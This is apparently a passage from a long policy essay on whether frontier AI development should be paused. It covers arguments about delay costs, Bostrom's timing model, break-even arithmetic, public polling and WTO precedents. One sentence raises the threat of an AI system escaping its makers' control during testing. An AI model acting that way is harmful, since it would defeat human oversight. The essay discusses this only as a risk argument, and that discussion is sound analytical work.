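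Miles thought this would be a bad rule for most AI. Normally, he said, a company releases a system, people find out that it is biased and complain, the government may step in, and the company fixes it. If every company had to prove beforehand that its system had no problems, everything would slow down, and many other problems would go unsolved for longer. He thought the delay would do more harm than the mistakes.

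Elmore asked what would happen if a powerful AI's first mistakes were too big to correct. Miles largely agreed with her about AGI. He said that if AGI automates research, the world might get fifty years of new technology in one year. He also thought ordinary technology mostly turns out well because it helps people get what they want, and most people want good things, whereas an AGI might get what *it* wants. So they disagreed mainly about how many kinds of AI the rule should cover.

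Miles's argument is right about software for sorting photographs, where a mistake does little harm and the company can learn from it. But the argument assumes that everyone survives the mistake and can try again. Requiring developers to prove safety only for the most capable systems would avoid most of the losses he described, but not all, because some of the useful inventions may come from those systems.

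It is harder to say what would count as proof. A drug company can test a pill on a few volunteers before selling it to millions of patients. But Elmore said she was not sure there is any safe way to find out whether a very advanced AI is safe, since it may have to be powerful before anyone can see how it uses that power. If she is right, requiring developers to prove safety amounts to a ban, and campaigners should defend it as one.

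No AI will ever carry zero risk, as one of the speakers pointed out, so somebody has to decide when the benefits justify the risk. Elmore thought campaigners could avoid deciding this, because most people are cautious about dangers like these. That may be true of a campaign, but a regulator has to decide. The FDA approves drugs that it knows will harm some patients, because it expects them to help many more.

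### The technology bucket error

Miles did not want campaigners to rely on arguments that would also have applied to the internet, because people can reply that the internet turned out fine. Elmore (2023) argues in *The "technology" bucket error* that this reply is a mistake. She borrows the term "bucket error" from Anna Salamon, whose example is a girl who cries over a misspelt word because she thinks writers never misspell anything. The girl has put two separate things, being a writer and being good at spelling, into one bucket.

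Elmore thinks people do the same with technology. A plough, a butterfly hair clip, a computer virus and a glucose monitor are all technology, but we can't learn anything useful about the virus from the plough's success. Enthusiasts also tend to leave nuclear and chemical weapons out of technology's record, although governments have restricted both and few people think the world is worse off for it. She makes the same criticism of people who distrust all technology. She says AI is a technology, but that we could just as accurately call it a weapon or, once AGI arrives, an alien mind, and we would expect something different from it under each label.

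Matthew Barnett, replying to her essay, mostly agreed but defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb. He compared it to "lying is bad", which is sensible to believe even though some lies are justified, because believing it leads us to look for strong evidence before making an exception. He also suspected that many people are too pessimistic about new things, and that this affects how they judge AI. When Elmore asked why he did not already see AI as an exception, he answered that it could cure diseases and make everyone rich, and that he had seen no good argument for expecting catastrophe.

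Another commenter, Julian Hazell, pointed out that someone could think AI has a 90 percent chance of turning out wonderfully and still find the other 10 percent unacceptable. Barnett replied that he too thought the risk of extinction was far too high and wanted careful regulation. He had been defending only a claim about the most likely outcome.

Barnett's rule of thumb is therefore compatible with a pause. A good record is evidence of what usually happens, which helps us estimate how much we lose by waiting. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, and it could never include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to keep it. Elmore's argument has a similar limit. If we can't infer from the history of ploughs and vaccines that AI is safe, we also can't infer from the history of nerve gas that it is dangerous, so campaigners have to argue from what AI systems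 are like.

### "Delay could hurt me too"

A person who is ill can use the argument "don't do things that could hurt me" against the people who make it. Suppose a woman with motor neurone disease has about three years to live, and AI would find a treatment in two years, but a pause would delay it to twelve. The pause would lead to her death, so she has as much reason to object to it as her neighbour has to object to the AI. This is the strongest argument against a pause, because it accepts everything the campaigners say about endangering people without their consent.

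In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". His examples included deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. In *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, 404 Media accused him of attacking a straw man, since nearly everyone likes technology in the abstract, including hammers and indoor plumbing. That is true, and Elmore makes the same complaint about the bucket, but it does not address what delay could mean for the woman with three years to live.

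Most people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but according to Grace, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. Nobody accuses chemists who spent the 1930s working on dyes of murder, even though they could have saved some of the people who died.

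A ban is different because the government would be stopping people who want to help. If someone holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns, we say that person did more than fail to rescue the swimmer. The philosopher Matthew Hanser argued in *Killing, Letting Die, and Preventing People from Being Saved* (1999) that we should treat this as a separate kind of act, not simply as killing or letting die. Campaigners for a pause therefore can't excuse themselves by pointing out that the disease caused the deaths.

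But it matters why someone holds the lifeguard back. If he is about to drive a speedboat through a crowd of bathers to reach the drowning man, a person who takes his keys prevents a rescue but does not murder anyone. She made a terrible mistake if the chance of hitting a bather was tiny, and she did the right thing if it was large. Andreessen's charge holds only if AI poses no comparable danger to bystanders, which the campaigners deny.

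### Golden Rice

Critics of precaution often cite Golden Rice. In 2000 a team led by Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had engineered rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the rice, and governments were slow to approve it. The Philippines let farmers grow it in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

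In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of life over about a decade because of the delay. In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates asked in a joint letter how many poor people must die before we consider this a crime against humanity.

Other researchers doubt that campaigners caused most of the delay. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the rice was not ready because breeders were still struggling to match the yields of ordinary varieties. The first version also contained much less beta-carotene than a later one. Meanwhile, health workers were giving children vitamin A capsules. To work out what people lost through a delay, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the campaign, and account for any other way of getting the same benefit.

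Golden Rice is still a serious warning to anyone who thinks disliking a technology is reason enough to stop it. Its opponents never showed that eating it hurts people, and the children who needed it had little say. The case is a weaker argument against pausing AI, because a failed crop would not have killed everyone, and a government could have stopped farmers from planting it. Campaigners for a pause have to show that the danger they warn of is bigger and better supported than the ones Greenpeace described.

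### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom tries to work out how long a delay is worth its cost in lives. His comparison between launching superintelligence now and never launching it leaves out the possibility of waiting until it is safer, so he also has a model of timing. Before the launch, everyone has the same chance of dying each year, *m*₀. After a successful launch it falls to *m*₁. The chance that the launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a steady rate *r* as researchers make progress on safety. People's average life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

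*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 percent, to match an average of 40 remaining years, and *m*₁ at about 0.07 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year (*r* of about 0.105), the best wait is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent instead, the best wait is a little over nine years. In both cases, the launch goes ahead with a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

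These answers depend heavily on the death rate. The 2.5 percent annual rate in Bostrom's simple model would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The model overstates deaths in the near future because it gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, regardless of age. With the actual death rate of about 0.78 percent, the best wait in the 20 percent case rises from eight months to about eleven years, or slightly less if we allow for people growing older in the meantime. The risk at launch is then about 6 percent.

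This correction matters less in his more elaborate models, which assume that safety research will speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow down again when they have solved the easier problems. These models also give less weight to years in the distant future. When he cut the death rate before launch much further than this correction does, the best pauses grew longer, but not dramatically. In many of the cases he tried, the best plan was what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach AGI quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely.

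So Bostrom favours a pause in many cases, but a later and shorter one than PauseAI US wants. His advice depends on people being able to stop at the right moment, even with a finished AGI in front of them and rivals close behind. It also depends on the system not being dangerous until somebody decides to launch it. If a system could escape its makers' control during testing, it would not be safe to build it first and then pause before launch.

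Häggström doubts that most people would accept gambles like these. He guesses that the average person would not accept a 20 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030, or even a 1 percent risk, for a chance to live to 1,000. A survey that Bostrom cites of hospital patients aged 80 or over gives this guess some support. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. Bostrom uses the survey to show that old people value staying alive, but it also suggests that they might not gamble the time they have on a promise of something much better.

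The calculation also changes if we care about humanity's survival as well as the people alive now. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compared the risk of launching AGI with the other risks humanity faces while it waits. On that approach, we should keep waiting as long as each year of safety work improves our chance of surviving the launch by more than the chance that something else wipes us out that year. If a year's work cuts the launch risk from 5 percent to 4.5 percent, and the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent, it is better to wait, even though 62 million people will die in the meantime. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to launch at a risk of a few percent.

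Medicine may also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could make the best launch date considerably later, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is. Grace thinks narrow AI could do a lot for medicine, perhaps more if companies gave it the effort they now put into general systems, though she notes that others disagree. If Grace is right, a pause limited to frontier AI would harm the woman with motor neurone disease much less than she fears.

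### The break-even point

We can check the argument about delay with a simpler sum that does not need Bostrom's 1,400-year lives. Suppose a pause lasts *T* years, *D* people die each year, and AI could prevent a fraction *f* of those deaths. The pause then costs *f* × *D* × *T* lives. If a catastrophe would kill *L* people, and the pause lowers its probability by *d*, the pause saves *d* × *L* lives on average. It therefore pays when

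*d* × *L* > *f* × *D* × *T*, or *d* > (*f* × *D* × *T*) / *L*.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, 60 million people would die during a ten-year pause whom AI could have saved (0.1 × 60 million × 10). Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the pause would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). Cutting it from 5 percent to 4 percent would be enough, but not to 4.5 percent.

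Each row below changes one thing about this example unless it says otherwise.

| Assumption | The pause must lower the risk by more than |
|---|---|
| The example as it stands | 0.75 points |
| The pause lasts one year | 0.075 points |
| The pause lasts thirty years | 2.25 points |
| AI could prevent half of all deaths | 3.75 points |
| AI could prevent all deaths | 7.5 points |
| AI could prevent half of all deaths, and the pause lasts thirty years | 11.25 points |
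| The catastrophe would kill one person in ten | 7.5 points |
| We count years of life: 10 for each person AI saves, 40 for each person a catastrophe kills | 0.19 points |
| AI would also have removed a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from other causes | 1.75 points |
| Extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives | 0.06 points |

If a ten-year pause makes every later cure arrive ten years late, the people who die because of it include those whom AI would have saved decades from now, when it was much better at medicine. Estimates of the deaths caused by a pause should therefore use the fraction of deaths that AI would eventually prevent, rather than the fraction it could prevent during the pause, which may be small. For someone who expects AI to cure ageing, that fraction is close to 1, and a pause would have to lower the risk by several percentage points to be worthwhile.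 The pause would cause fewer deaths if other research would have found the same cures a few years later anyway.

The calculation also limits how long a pause should last. Suppose a pause would lower the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points, saving 400 million lives on average. If AI could prevent a tenth of deaths, a pause of up to 67 years would save more lives than it lost. If AI could prevent nearly all deaths, the limit would be less than seven years. This is a problem for Elmore's indefinite pause, unless the danger is very large or people who don't yet exist count for a great deal.

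Campaigners also have to say how much a pause would lower the risk, which is a separate question from how large the risk is. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and a pause leaves it at 10 percent, the lives lost to the delay are lost for nothing. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. Companies might move to countries with weaker rules, or governments might exempt their armed forces and carry on in secret. Chips and software could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast when it ends. Grace is more hopeful about what even a one-year pause could achieve, because research continues, public opinion can change quickly, and governments that won't cooperate now may do so later.

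### What the sum leaves out

Counting lives saved and lost assumes that stopping a rescue is as bad as killing, as Andreessen believes. Someone who thinks that killing is ten times worse should multiply the deaths from a catastrophe by ten, which lowers the break-even reduction in risk in the example from 0.75 to 0.075 points. Even on Andreessen's view, it does not follow that every delay is murder, because a pause that lowers the risk by more than 0.75 points saves more lives than it loses.

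The sum also leaves out who gains and who loses. The people who die because of a pause would mostly be old or ill, while a catastrophe would take the most years of life from children. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to people who are badly off usually favours an earlier launch, but a poor family with healthy children may disagree. The sum also doesn't show that either side has consented to the risk it faces.

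Many of people's hopes and fears about AI concern things other than deaths. A pause could prolong poverty that AI would have relieved, but it could also give workers and governments time to adapt. Enforcing it would require money and restrict some freedom, and Bostrom fears it could eventually lead to a totalitarian system of control. These effects could matter more than the difference between 0.5 and 1 percentage point, but there is no obvious way to measure them in lives.

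Nobody can measure how much a pause would reduce risk, which is the most important number, so it still matters who has the burden of proof. Courts sometimes give the burden to whoever can most easily get the evidence, which suggests dividing it here. The companies know how their systems behave in tests and can be expected to show what they have found. They can't be expected to show that a treaty would work, so campaigners should have to explain how a pause would make people safer and when it would end.

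## What the public accepts

A campaign that works through elected governments needs a lot of people to agree with it, and Elmore thinks most people already do. In early 2024 she told The Inside View that she was repeatedly surprised at protests by how readily strangers understood the problem. She tells them that companies are making something very intelligent without knowing how to control it, and asks what would happen to us if we lost our own advantage in intelligence. She doesn't tell them that AI will make humanity extinct. Some of the people she met had no realistic idea of how AI might hurt them, but still said something like "that sounds really powerful. I'm not okay with that".

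That reaction is the closest thing in the interview to "don't do things that could hurt me," a phrase that does not appear there. The reaction is also easier to live by than that rule, because someone can object to powerful machines that nobody controls and still drive to work.

Elmore's reports show that a stranger can follow the argument in a short conversation, but not how many people agree with it. People who stop to talk to someone with a handful of flyers are probably more sympathetic than people who walk past, and it is easier to agree with a friendly volunteer than to argue with her. They also don't have to give anything up. In the dialogue that Elmore and colleagues published, one speaker said that waiting a bit longer for safer AGI was a fair trade for most of the world. The other replied that people are in no hurry for AGI because they don't realise it is possible or what it would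 mean for them. Someone who learned that waiting might mean missing a cure could well give a different answer.

Some evidence supports Elmore's decision not to lead with extinction. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, which opposes campaigns like hers, describes a large study in which a British group tested messages meant to alarm people about AI. The claim that AI will cause human extinction largely failed. Messages about warfare and environmental damage worked better, and messages about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. These findings help a campaign more than they help the argument for a pause. A father who signs a petition because of what chatbots say to children has a good reason to want rules for chatbots, but that is not a good reason to limit the computation used to train a model.

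### How people judge risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr used the risks people already live with to estimate how much risk they will accept. For activities such as flying, hunting, skiing and using electric power, he compared the estimated deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit, measured by what people spent on the activity or what it added to their incomes. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also found that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they will tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

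If both results are right, a benefit ten times as large makes up for having no choice, because 10³ is 1,000. Starr's figures therefore suggest that people will tolerate being endangered without their consent if they get enough in return, and AI companies promise a great deal. The figures do not support a flat rule against endangering people without their consent.

Starr assumed that if a society puts up with a risk, its members accept it. But a family living next to a chemical plant may be unable to afford to move. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to nuclear power, and how much risk would be acceptable for each.

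The members thought that most of the 30 were too risky. They saw little connection between how dangerous something was and how much good it did. This is a problem for Starr's argument, because it suggests that society had not already struck a balance they were happy with. But they were willing to accept more risk from things that did more good. The study is small, and its members were not typical Americans. It is still a reason to read polls on AI carefully, because people who want most things to be safer tell us little about their view of AI in particular when they say it should be safer too.

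Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviewed later work, including a study in which people rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics. Two groups of characteristics explained most of the differences. People *dread* a hazard if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and if the people in danger are not the ones who benefit. A hazard is *unknown* if it is new, hard to observe, slow to cause harm or poorly understood by scientists. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

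Superintelligence would score very high on both. Most people have no say in it, nobody knows how to control it, a failure could kill everyone, and even the companies building it do not fully understand their systems. A chatbot on a phone is very different, since it is familiar and its user can switch it off. People's opinions of "AI" may therefore depend on which one they have in mind.

Dread is not evidence that something is dangerous. The League's members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 activities and technologies, while risk experts ranked it twentieth. The experts mostly judged risk by annual deaths, and nuclear power caused very few. But annual deaths are a poor measure of risk for a technology whose worst accident has not happened yet. Slovic thought the public was sometimes wrong about the facts but also cared about things the death counts left out, such as who bears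 the risk and whether an accident could be catastrophic.

### Opposition whatever the benefits

Some people may oppose a technology for reasons that have little to do with risk. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin argued this in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016). They surveyed Americans who matched the population in gender, age and income, and found that 64 percent opposed genetically modified (GM) food. Of those opponents, 71 percent, or 45 percent of everyone surveyed, agreed that governments should prohibit it no matter its risks and benefits.

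These absolute opponents were more easily disgusted than other people, and felt more disgust at the thought of someone eating GM food. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions after Scott and colleagues controlled for people's views of the risks and benefits. They concluded that evidence about safety would not persuade many of these opponents.

Edward Royzman and colleagues disagreed in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (2020), arguing that people who give the absolutist answer are mostly worried about consequences. A survey could hide this. Suppose a woman believes that GM food causes cancer. When a researcher asks whether it should be illegal even if the risks are minor and the benefits are great, she may say yes because she doesn't believe the risks could be minor.

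If Scott and colleagues are right, many opponents of GM food want a ban that Mill would call unjust, since they would want it even if the food hurt nobody. If Royzman and colleagues are right, most opponents have the kind of reason Mill asked for, but they may be mistaken about the facts, and better evidence could change their minds.

In the nine studies reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people did not want machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, even when the decisions had good results. People minded less if the machine only advised a human. They were objecting to machines making certain decisions, so the finding supports leaving those decisions to humans more strongly than it supports halting AI training.

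Few polls on a pause show whether opponents of frontier AI are absolutists. Pollsters usually ask whether companies should stop *until* someone has shown that AI is safe. People who would accept further development after that can say yes, and so can people who would never accept it. To distinguish the two groups, pollsters would have to ask whether respondents would still want to ban an AI system that they themselves believed was safe.

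Attitudes to AI in general do not look absolutist. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist commenting on Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), said the public "isn't rejecting AI outright". Most respondents saw promise in medical uses and supported using AI to identify criminal suspects, but they were more worried about AI in classrooms.

### What the polls asked

In her 2026 interview with Shapira, Elmore said that 60 to 80 percent of the American public supports her group's platform, depending on which part of it a pollster asks about. Several recent polls have results in that range, but not all of them measure support for a pause, and some of the organisations behind them want a particular answer.

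News organisations and universities ran some of these polls. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll by AP-NORC, a joint project of the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News poll. Quinnipiac University's polling institute produced *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

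Advocacy groups published other surveys. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published one two years after its open letter calling for a six-month pause. Demand Progress, a campaign group that wants stricter oversight of AI companies, published its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that works on AI policy, published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

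Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

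| Poll | People asked | What they agreed with or chose | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 64% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same adults, same question | Slow down | 47% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same adults, another question | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI down | 86% |
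| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | More than 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% |
| Fox News, in Balara | Registered voters, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, rather than rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
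| Demand Progress | Registered voters, September 2025 | Companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them | 79% |

Data for Progress asked people whether they supported the Sanders–Casar bill, and 68 percent did. Within weeks of that poll, Quinnipiac let people choose among four options, and only 30 percent chose to stop, while many more chose to slow down. So a large majority of Americans will support a pause if the only alternative is to oppose it, but most of them would prefer something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

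The bill also combines several measures, so it might attract voters who only want a federal AI regulator as well as voters who only want to ban superintelligence. Asking about superintelligence alone can produce a lower figure. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that just over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

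Support usually falls when a question mentions a drawback. Demand Progress reports that 79 percent of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe, but only 57 percent wanted more government oversight if it meant slower progress. These are different policies, so the drawback may not explain the whole gap. Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for safety standards, which shows that people will accept some delay for some policies. But "slower progress" is vague, and neither question mentioned that a delay could lead to deaths or that AI might kill people without one.

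Small changes in wording can affect poll results. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a pause on some AI research, and estimated that 51 percent would support it and 25 percent oppose it. The polling company YouGov had tried several other wordings that spring and found 58 to 61 percent support. Fox News warns in one of its reports on AI that the wording and order of questions can influence results.

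A similar gap appeared in September 2026. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, but *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that only half of the voters in another poll said so. AP-NORC's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The two polls asked different groups of people and may have offered them different answers. Only 8 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too slowly, so there is little sign that Americans want it to go faster.

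A sponsor's interests do not always explain a poll's result. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and 80 percent said it should. The sponsor was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Since its poll and Demand Progress's both found that about four in five people favoured safety, it is reasonable to believe that most Americans want safety rules, though neither result shows that most want a halt.

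### Using AI and wanting it slowed

Americans are using AI more but liking it less. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* found that 51 percent had used it for research, up from 37 percent in April 2025. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 76 percent of the 1,397 adults in the poll said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a worse balance of positive and negative views than ICE, the agency that arrests and deports immigrants.

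People may like the AI they have and be afraid of what comes next. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021, yet 73 percent were willing to let it help them at least a little with everyday tasks.

Another explanation is that many people use AI because others do. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll that Public Citizen (2026) cites, 66 percent agreed that AI development needs to slow down, while 76 percent felt that people need to keep up with it. Someone can consistently hold both views. For example, if everyone else in an office has started using AI to write reports, a worker who refuses will look slow, so she might use it too, although she would rather nobody did. Refusing on her own would put her at a disadvantage and change nothing, whereas a law would slow everyone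 down at once.

Elmore expected people to become less willing to limit AI as they used it more. She told The Inside View in 2024 that polls showed strong support for regulation partly because people thought they didn't need AI. She predicted that once AI helped them in a few ways, even unimportant ones, they would feel more positive about it. She called this "entanglement" and thought it was a reason to pause soon.

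So far, the American public as a whole has not warmed to AI in this way. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes towards AI improved for two years and then cooled, especially among young adults, who had led in adopting AI according to AP-NORC (2025). But these are averages for whole groups, so the people who use AI most may have grown fonder of it while others turned against it. Elmore's prediction may also hold for people who depend on AI emotionally. The poll questions are mostly about slowing development, not about taking away a chatbot that people already talk to every night.

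### Accepting the principle and acting on it

A person can agree that companies should not endanger others without believing that AI companies do. Even if she believes both, she may not care enough to change her vote.

Agreement with the principle is very broad and includes some people who aren't convinced of the danger. In Demand Progress's survey, 66 percent of registered voters believed that AI could be used in dangerous ways within a few years, and 79 percent wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release. So at least 13 percent wanted proof of safety without saying that they expected danger. These voters seem to share Elmore's view of who should bear the burden of proof, at least when a company is about to release a product. The survey question did not cover whether companies should have to prove anything before training a system.

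Fewer people are sure that AI itself is the danger. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but about half of them were only "somewhat concerned". Someone can be somewhat concerned about a danger she thinks is very unlikely. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Worry about people misusing AI is a better reason for checks on customers than for a halt. Others have different concerns. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026) that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

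Polls are less helpful about priorities, because people can call as many things important as they like. About 80 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and about half said it about promoting innovation. Respondents did not have to choose between these aims or weigh AI against food prices. Voters also had no obvious party to choose on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

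Politicians have so far been more willing to oppose data centres than AI itself. In August 2026, Axios asked likely Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's idea of halting AI (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff said the congresswoman was leading a House bill for a moratorium on data centres, but declined to comment on a halt to AI. Ro Khanna said he supported a pause on building data centres in three states. Data centres affect voters where they live. In Quinnipiac's March poll, as Texas Scorecard reports, 65 percent opposed having one in their community, citing reasons that included electricity costs and water use. A ban on new data centres could slow the training of frontier models, but people who support a ban because of their electricity bills may lose interest if a company offers to pay them.

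Nearly all this evidence comes from the United States. In the 2023 dialogue, one speaker said that most of the world's people prefer to avoid risks like those from AI, but Elmore and colleagues acknowledged in a note that the polls behind the claim were of Americans. Views in other countries can be quite different. In 2025 Pew surveyed people in 25 countries, and in the typical country 34 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50 percent in the United States and 16 percent in South Korea. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cited an Ipsos survey in which 83 percent of people in China said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The Chinese figure is probably weak evidence of attitudes to superintelligence, and Ipsos's online samples in China overrepresent people in cities.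 Even so, PauseAI US, which wants a treaty that would bind both countries, cannot assume that Chinese citizens want one because Americans do.

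## How law treats refusal without proof of harm

A government that refuses a technology because its people don't want it may have to defend the refusal in court, where most judges do not apply Mill's harm principle. How much evidence of harm judges require depends on who is refusing and what reason they give. A legislature can ban many products with hardly any such evidence, but someone who sues to stop a neighbour's project needs strong evidence.

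### Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed to limits on when they may keep out each other's goods. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the European Union (EU) had stopped approving genetically modified (GM) products. Officials had not finished processing applications, though no European law imposed a halt. The EU denied that there was a moratorium, but the panel hearing the case found that one had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006).

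The panel applied the SPS Agreement, a treaty on health measures against food hazards, pests and diseases. The treaty requires a country that makes products go through an approval procedure to complete it without undue delay. The panel found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in dispute, and Europe lost this part of the case on that ground. The panel did not find that the moratorium itself broke the treaty's rules on risk assessment and scientific evidence.

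Six European countries had also banned particular GM products after the EU approved them. The panel ruled against these bans because the countries had not based them on proper risk assessments. The treaty lets a country act provisionally when scientists know too little to assess a risk. But *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the panel's interim report, explains that Europe's own scientific committees had already studied these products. The panel concluded that there was enough evidence for an assessment, and that the committees' work did not support the bans.

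The case mainly shows that a government needs a risk assessment to support refusing a product on health grounds, and that it cannot lawfully refuse a product by leaving the application undecided. The WTO panel did not examine whether the GM products were safe, or whether Europe could require approval before companies sold them. It is therefore a mistake to cite the case as proof that GM food is safe or that Europe had no right to be cautious, as people sometimes do. The panel also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle is part of general international law, because it could resolve the dispute without doing so.

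### Seal products and public morals

In 2009 the EU banned the import and sale of most seal products because many Europeans thought the hunts were cruel. It exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, products from culls to manage fish stocks and other marine resources, and goods that travellers brought home for themselves. Canada and Norway complained to the WTO, whose main treaty on trade in goods allows restrictions that are necessary to protect public morals. WTO panels have defined public morals as a community's standards of right and wrong conduct.

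Canada argued that the EU had to identify a risk to those morals. It also argued that Europeans could not claim that seal hunting fell below their standards, because they tolerated similar suffering in slaughterhouses and deer hunts. In 2014, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected these arguments. It thought that scientific methods for assessing health risks were of little use for assessing morals. The EU did not have to identify a risk, state its exact moral standard, or treat deer the same way as seals.

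The EU did need some evidence. The original panel looked at the history of the ban and at other European animal welfare laws, and concluded that Europeans regarded the treatment of animals as a moral matter. It also found that the ban did some good by reducing demand for seal products and helping Europeans avoid products from inhumane hunts.

The EU still lost because of how it applied the indigenous exception. Nearly all products from Greenland qualified, but most from Canada and Norway did not. *Sealing the Deal*, a commentary by Robert Howse, Joanna Langille and Katie Sykes for the American Society of International Law, describes three faults. The EU had not tried to make indigenous hunts less cruel, its vague wording could let in products from commercial hunts, and it could have done more to help Canadian Inuit use the exception. In 2015 the EU tightened this exception, dropped another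 for culls, and kept the ban.

Critics thought the Appellate Body had made refusal too easy. *The Public Morals Exception After Seals* (2014) asks what would stop a country from declaring that its people abhor any product it wants to keep out. Howse and colleagues answer that the moral concern must be genuine, and that the treaty forbids arbitrary discrimination and disguised protection for local businesses. This answer deals with governments that lie about their motives, but it does not address a country whose people sincerely abhor something harmless, because the test examines only what Hart called positive morality, the morality a society actually holds.

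### Opting out of approved crops

*Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) later gave EU members two lawful ways to refuse to let farmers grow a GM crop that the EU has approved as safe.

1. It can ask for its territory to be left out of the crop's approval, without giving a reason. If the company that holds the approval does not insist on keeping the territory in within 30 days, the exclusion goes ahead.
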